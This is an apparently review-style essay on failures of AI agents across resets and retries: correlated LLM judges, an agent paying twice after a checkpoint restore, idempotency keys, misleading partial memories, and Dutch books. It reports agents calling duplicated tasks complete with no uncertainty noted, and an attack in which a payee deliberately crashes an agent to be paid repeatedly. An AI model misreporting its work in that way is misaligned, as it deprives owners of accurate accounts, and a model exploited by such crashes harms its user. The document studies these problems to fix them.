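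Using different models helps less than the number of models suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges built from five open-weight models gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a group of six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of those eleven was right slightly less often than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

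Votes can even be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

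## Resets in working agents: repeated payments, lost records and the uses of forgetting

The recorded losses from working agents come from doing the same thing twice, which is simpler than a Dutch book. In an example from *ACRFence*, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number and sends the money. It then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent sends the money again with a new reference number. The bank uses reference numbers to catch repeated requests, so it treats the second transfer as a separate payment. Bob receives $1,000 in total, and both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

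The crash could be an accident, or Bob could cause it deliberately. If he can keep causing it, each crash brings him another $500.

The paper, from March 2026, tested this with Claude Code running on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and used Claude Code's built-in checkpoint feature. The simulated bank looked for duplicate reference numbers. The checkpoint came after the agent had finished its checks but before it paid. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Ten trials of one fairly small model aren't enough to estimate how often this happens in practice, but there is little doubt that the restore caused the second payment. The tests also showed that a restored agent can reuse a single-use permission if the service that checks it keeps no record of earlier use.

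The paper also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated or irreversible actions in every one. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

| Main problem found | Frameworks, with the number of issues reported |
|---|---|
| Tool calls run again when the agent resumes or a user approves an action | LangGraph (at least 8), Claude Code (5) |
| Steps, messages or tool calls happen twice during a run | CrewAI (5), AutoGen (3), OpenAI Agents (3), LiveKit (2), OpenHands (1), Vercel AI (1) |
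| Retries or replayed notifications repeat an action, such as a charge | OpenClaw (6), n8n (3) |
| Undoing goes too far or not far enough | Google ADK (4), Cursor (4) |

Many of these reports don't involve a restore, so the survey is better evidence that agents repeat actions than that restores usually cause the repetition. A LangGraph maintainer did confirm that steps run again when execution resumes and said the design makes this hard to fix.

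### Why better beliefs don't prevent the second payment

The restored agent can't tell a first attempt from a second, just as the absent-minded driver can't tell which exit he is at. Its beliefs may still be reasonable. If its operator restores one run in a thousand after a payment, then whether the agent is a halfer or a thirder, it should be at least 99.9% confident that Bob has not yet been paid. With that confidence, paying him is the right decision.

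A cleverer decision rule doesn't help much either. Suppose Bob always crashes the agent once, right after the first payment, and leaving the bill unpaid costs a $50 late fee. An agent that pays with probability *p* each time it faces the decision loses 50(1 − *p*) + 500*p*² dollars on average. Always paying loses $500 and never paying loses $50. The best plan is to pay 5% of the time, which loses $48.75, only $1.25 less than never paying. An agent that can look up its first payment pays once and loses nothing.

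The agent that always pays is certain to lose $500 here. As in the round trip across a reset, Bob profits because he remembers something the agent has forgotten. This isn't a Dutch book, though, because he offers no bets and doesn't need to know the agent's credences.

### Logs, request keys and forks

The obvious remedy is a log that the restore doesn't rewind, as it is for an agent that trades across a reset. *ACRFence* proposes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that vary between attempts, such as reference numbers and times, and compares those that show the agent's intent, such as the amount and recipient. If the new call matches an old one, the program returns the old result without paying again. If the call differs, the program blocks it,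 shows the agent the log, and requires an explicit fork onto a new, labelled branch.

Nobody had built this system when the paper came out. It assumes that every irreversible call goes through the logging program and that the language model judges intentions correctly. Two $500 payments to Bob could be one payment repeated by mistake or the correct payments for two invoices. A dishonest payee might also word its requests to mislead the model. The fork does avoid treating every new action after a restore as an error, which matters because people often restore an agent so that it will try something else.

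If the software writes the log entry after the payment, a crash in between leaves no record of the payment. If it writes the entry first, the log shows that the agent sent a request but not whether the request worked.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied agents that had sent a request, received no reply or an error message, and had to decide whether to send it again. These agents hadn't been reset. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 trials with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and counted how often an action took effect more than once.

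In the simplest case, where the request had worked but the reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of trials. But when the request was slow and took effect later, they duplicated it 56% of the time, because they checked, found nothing, and sent it again before the first request went through.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose a request times out. In one possible world it never takes effect, and in another it takes effect much later. Until then, every check gives the same result in both worlds, so they are in one information set for the agent. To be certain of finishing the job in the first world, the agent must resend the request at some point. If the original is slow enough, the agent will also resend it in the second world and cause a duplicate. This holds whatever probability the agent gives to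 each world. The experiment also confirmed that the agents couldn't tell such worlds apart. In matched pairs where one request had worked and the other hadn't, the agent's next action was the same 87% of the time, about as often as in two runs of a single world (82%).

If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long and then check whether the request went through. When every slow request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one action in 99% of trials. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour led to exactly one action in only 84% of trials, and the average task took 50 minutes.

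A better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a stable identifier attached to a request. The service acts on each key at most once, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the original result. The agent can then safely repeat a request until it gets an answer. This works only if the service supports keys and the agent sends the same key with the first request and every retry. The table gives the share of trials with a duplicate for four of the models.

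| What went wrong | Few services accept keys | Every service accepts keys | Every service accepts keys, and software attaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request worked, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| The request worked, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| The request timed out and took effect later | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| A batch of changes stopped halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
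| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Agents nearly always used keys when they could, and offering keys lowered the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a slow request's original key caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both times the action happened twice.

A restored agent makes that last mistake every time unless something stops it. The agents in Li's trials could still see the key they had used, but restoring an agent to a point before the payment erases the key from its context, which is why the bank's duplicate check failed in the *ACRFence* trials. The surrounding software therefore has to store the key outside the checkpoint or calculate it from something that survives the restore, such as an invoice number. An amount and a recipient aren't enough, because two monthly rent payments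 would then share a key and the landlord would receive only one of them.

Some common precautions make errors more common. Many software libraries automatically resend a failed request without telling the model. In Li's trials, this reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Under another safeguard, the agent was told that a check would run before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then didn't ask a human operator for help in most of the cases where it otherwise would have, and its rate of duplicates from slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

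The owner may not notice the loss. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

Few systems in the research literature can undo such mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents whose memory or other state persists between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any form of rollback. Some of the 27 can only restore an old memory or clean up a half-finished task, so even fewer can reverse a payment or another outside effect. The survey isn't exhaustive, but it suggests that researchers have put much more work into helping agents remember than into helping them recover from acting on a bad memory.

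### When an incomplete record is worse than none

In Li's trials, duplicates were less common on services where agents could not look up past requests (13%) than on services where they could (28% to 31%). The strongest agents asked the human operator 87% of the time when they could not check for themselves, but relied on sometimes outdated records when they could.

An agent's own notes can mislead it in the same way. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, gave models simple sums with a planted error. In one, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46, but a note wrongly gives the pens' subtotal as $27, so the model arrives at $55. A new session then begins with only a short memory of the first, and the user points out that the pens' subtotal is wrong. If the memory records only the $55 total, the model can't work out the right one and can either admit this or give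 a wrong answer.

| Model | Gave a wrong total when the memory kept only the old total | Gave a wrong total when the memory was empty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 86% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

So the partial memory was worse than none for four of the eight models. The other four declined to answer with either a partial or an empty memory. But when Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, those four gave the old wrong total between 72% and 100% of the time with the partial memory. With an empty memory they never gave that total, although their forced guesses were still wrong.

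The remedy is to keep the prices and quantities in the memory and leave out the total, which the model can recalculate. With this change, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 gave the right answer in at least 99% of cases. But if the list of items is too long for the memory, the model may add up only the items that remain. Claude Opus 4.8 did this without warning in all 96 such cases. When the memory also stated how many of the original items it contained, the model pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of the 96.

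Kwon found similar results on a customer-service benchmark, where the agent has to exchange an item for a customer. Models made the correct exchange 76% of the time when their memory kept the request behind the earlier decision, but 6% of the time when it kept only the decision. The strongest models passed the case to a human if they had that option. Without it, GPT-5.4 made a wrong exchange 79% of the time and Grok 4.3 92%, while Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused to act. An operator who restores an agent with incomplete notes should therefore make sure it can stop and ask.

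Kwon also had models play Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to find hidden ships. The model's memory kept a record of its earlier shots in one version but not in the other.

| Model | Record of shots | Shots at squares already fired at | Different squares per game | Hits per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 0.5% | 26.2 | 6.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 91% | 2.8 | 0.38 |
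| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.5% | 26.0 | 7.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 77% | 6.9 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 29% | 18.5 | 2.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 42% | 16.5 | 2.60 |

Without a record, Opus kept repeating the opening it considered best and fired at an average of 2.8 different squares per game. Llama, a far weaker model, chose less consistently and averaged 16.5. Neither Claude model mentioned that it couldn't tell where it had already fired.

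Randomizing has the same advantage here as it did for the driver. On a 36-square grid, an agent with no record that always makes the same choice covers one square, however many shots it takes, while one that fires 26 shots at random covers about 19 on average. Kwon calls the comparison between models only suggestive, because it rests on eight boards per condition and the stronger models were also less random. The overlap between strength and randomness matters less here, since the theory predicts that randomness is what helps an agent without a record.

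### When forgetting helps

Remembering everything can also be harmful. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Across seven models and four games, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. In the other 10, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

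Some of the declines were very large. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80. In a game about trusting another player with money, Gemma 3 12B's cooperation fell from 51% to under 10%, and its total reward fell by about 40%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that one defection provokes another, and that a long history keeps both in view for many rounds, which discourages the players from trusting each other again. To test whether the history's content or its length was responsible, they replaced it with an invented history of cooperation while keeping the prompt the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content was at least partly responsible. They also trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in one game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79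 percentage points across the four games.

These results don't support wiping an agent's memory completely. With no history, players mostly defected, and in two of the games they hardly cooperated at all. In the combinations where long histories did harm, cooperation was usually highest when players could see five rounds or fewer. The models were also open-weight and well behind the current leaders. Players with long memories missed out on gains, whereas Bob's second payment was money lost. An operator could avoid both problems by showing an agent only the last few rounds of a negotiation while keeping a complete record of its payments elsewhere.

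Forgetting can also make new deals possible if an agent can prove that it has forgotten. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes running agents on secure hardware that lets outsiders verify which program is running. The other party could then confirm that the program will delete certain information.

Their first application is to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it, the buyer already has it. Suppose a list of suppliers has a 50% chance of being worth $100 to a buyer and is otherwise worthless, and the seller wants $60. Without inspection, the list is worth only $50 to the buyer on average, so there is no sale. If the buyer can inspect the list and remember it without paying, the seller gets nothing. But if the buyer uses an agent that must forget the list unless it pays, the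 agent buys whenever the list is good. On average, the buyer then gains $20 and the seller receives $30.

The forgetting isn't total, because the buyer can infer from its refusal that the list was probably worthless. In Schlegel and Sun's model, agents also remember having chosen to forget, and other players can see this choice. Such an agent is better informed than one that its operator restores without warning, since it knows that information is missing and can be careful about trading with people who still have it.

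They also discuss bargaining, where an agent that can't remember earlier offers can't use them to build a reputation for stubbornness, and pricing, where a seller may do better if it can't use what it has learned about its customers. All of these uses require that no hidden copy of the information exists. Ordinary software can't prove this, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets even from secure hardware.

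### The search for a recorded Dutch book

Two searches of research preprints found no record of anyone selling a true Dutch book to a deployed agent. The searches didn't cover news reports, and a trader who had found such an agent would have good reason to keep quiet.

In the closest work, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated what a counterparty could have made by betting against 15 models. They asked each model for the probabilities of various stock price movements, with each question in a separate session, then treated the answers as prices and computed the largest guaranteed profit. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock would fall by up to one standard deviation, and 0.3833 that it would stay level or rise by less than one. It gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, although the parts add up to 0.7833. A counterparty who bought a ticket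 with a $1 payout on each part and sold one on the combined range would make about 3.3 cents whatever the stock did.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20 cents for the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied far less. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold, which is a risk for an agent whose customers write part of its prompt.

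Nobody could trade at these prices, so no money changed hands. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which proposes training language models against an opponent that searches for such bets, describes the results as "a measurement only". Filbry and colleagues also calculated Dutch books that nobody traded on. Neither study offered a model trades before and after a reset, so this round trip appears to be untested on language models. The repeated payments do show that agents act again on a state that their counterparties know is out of date.
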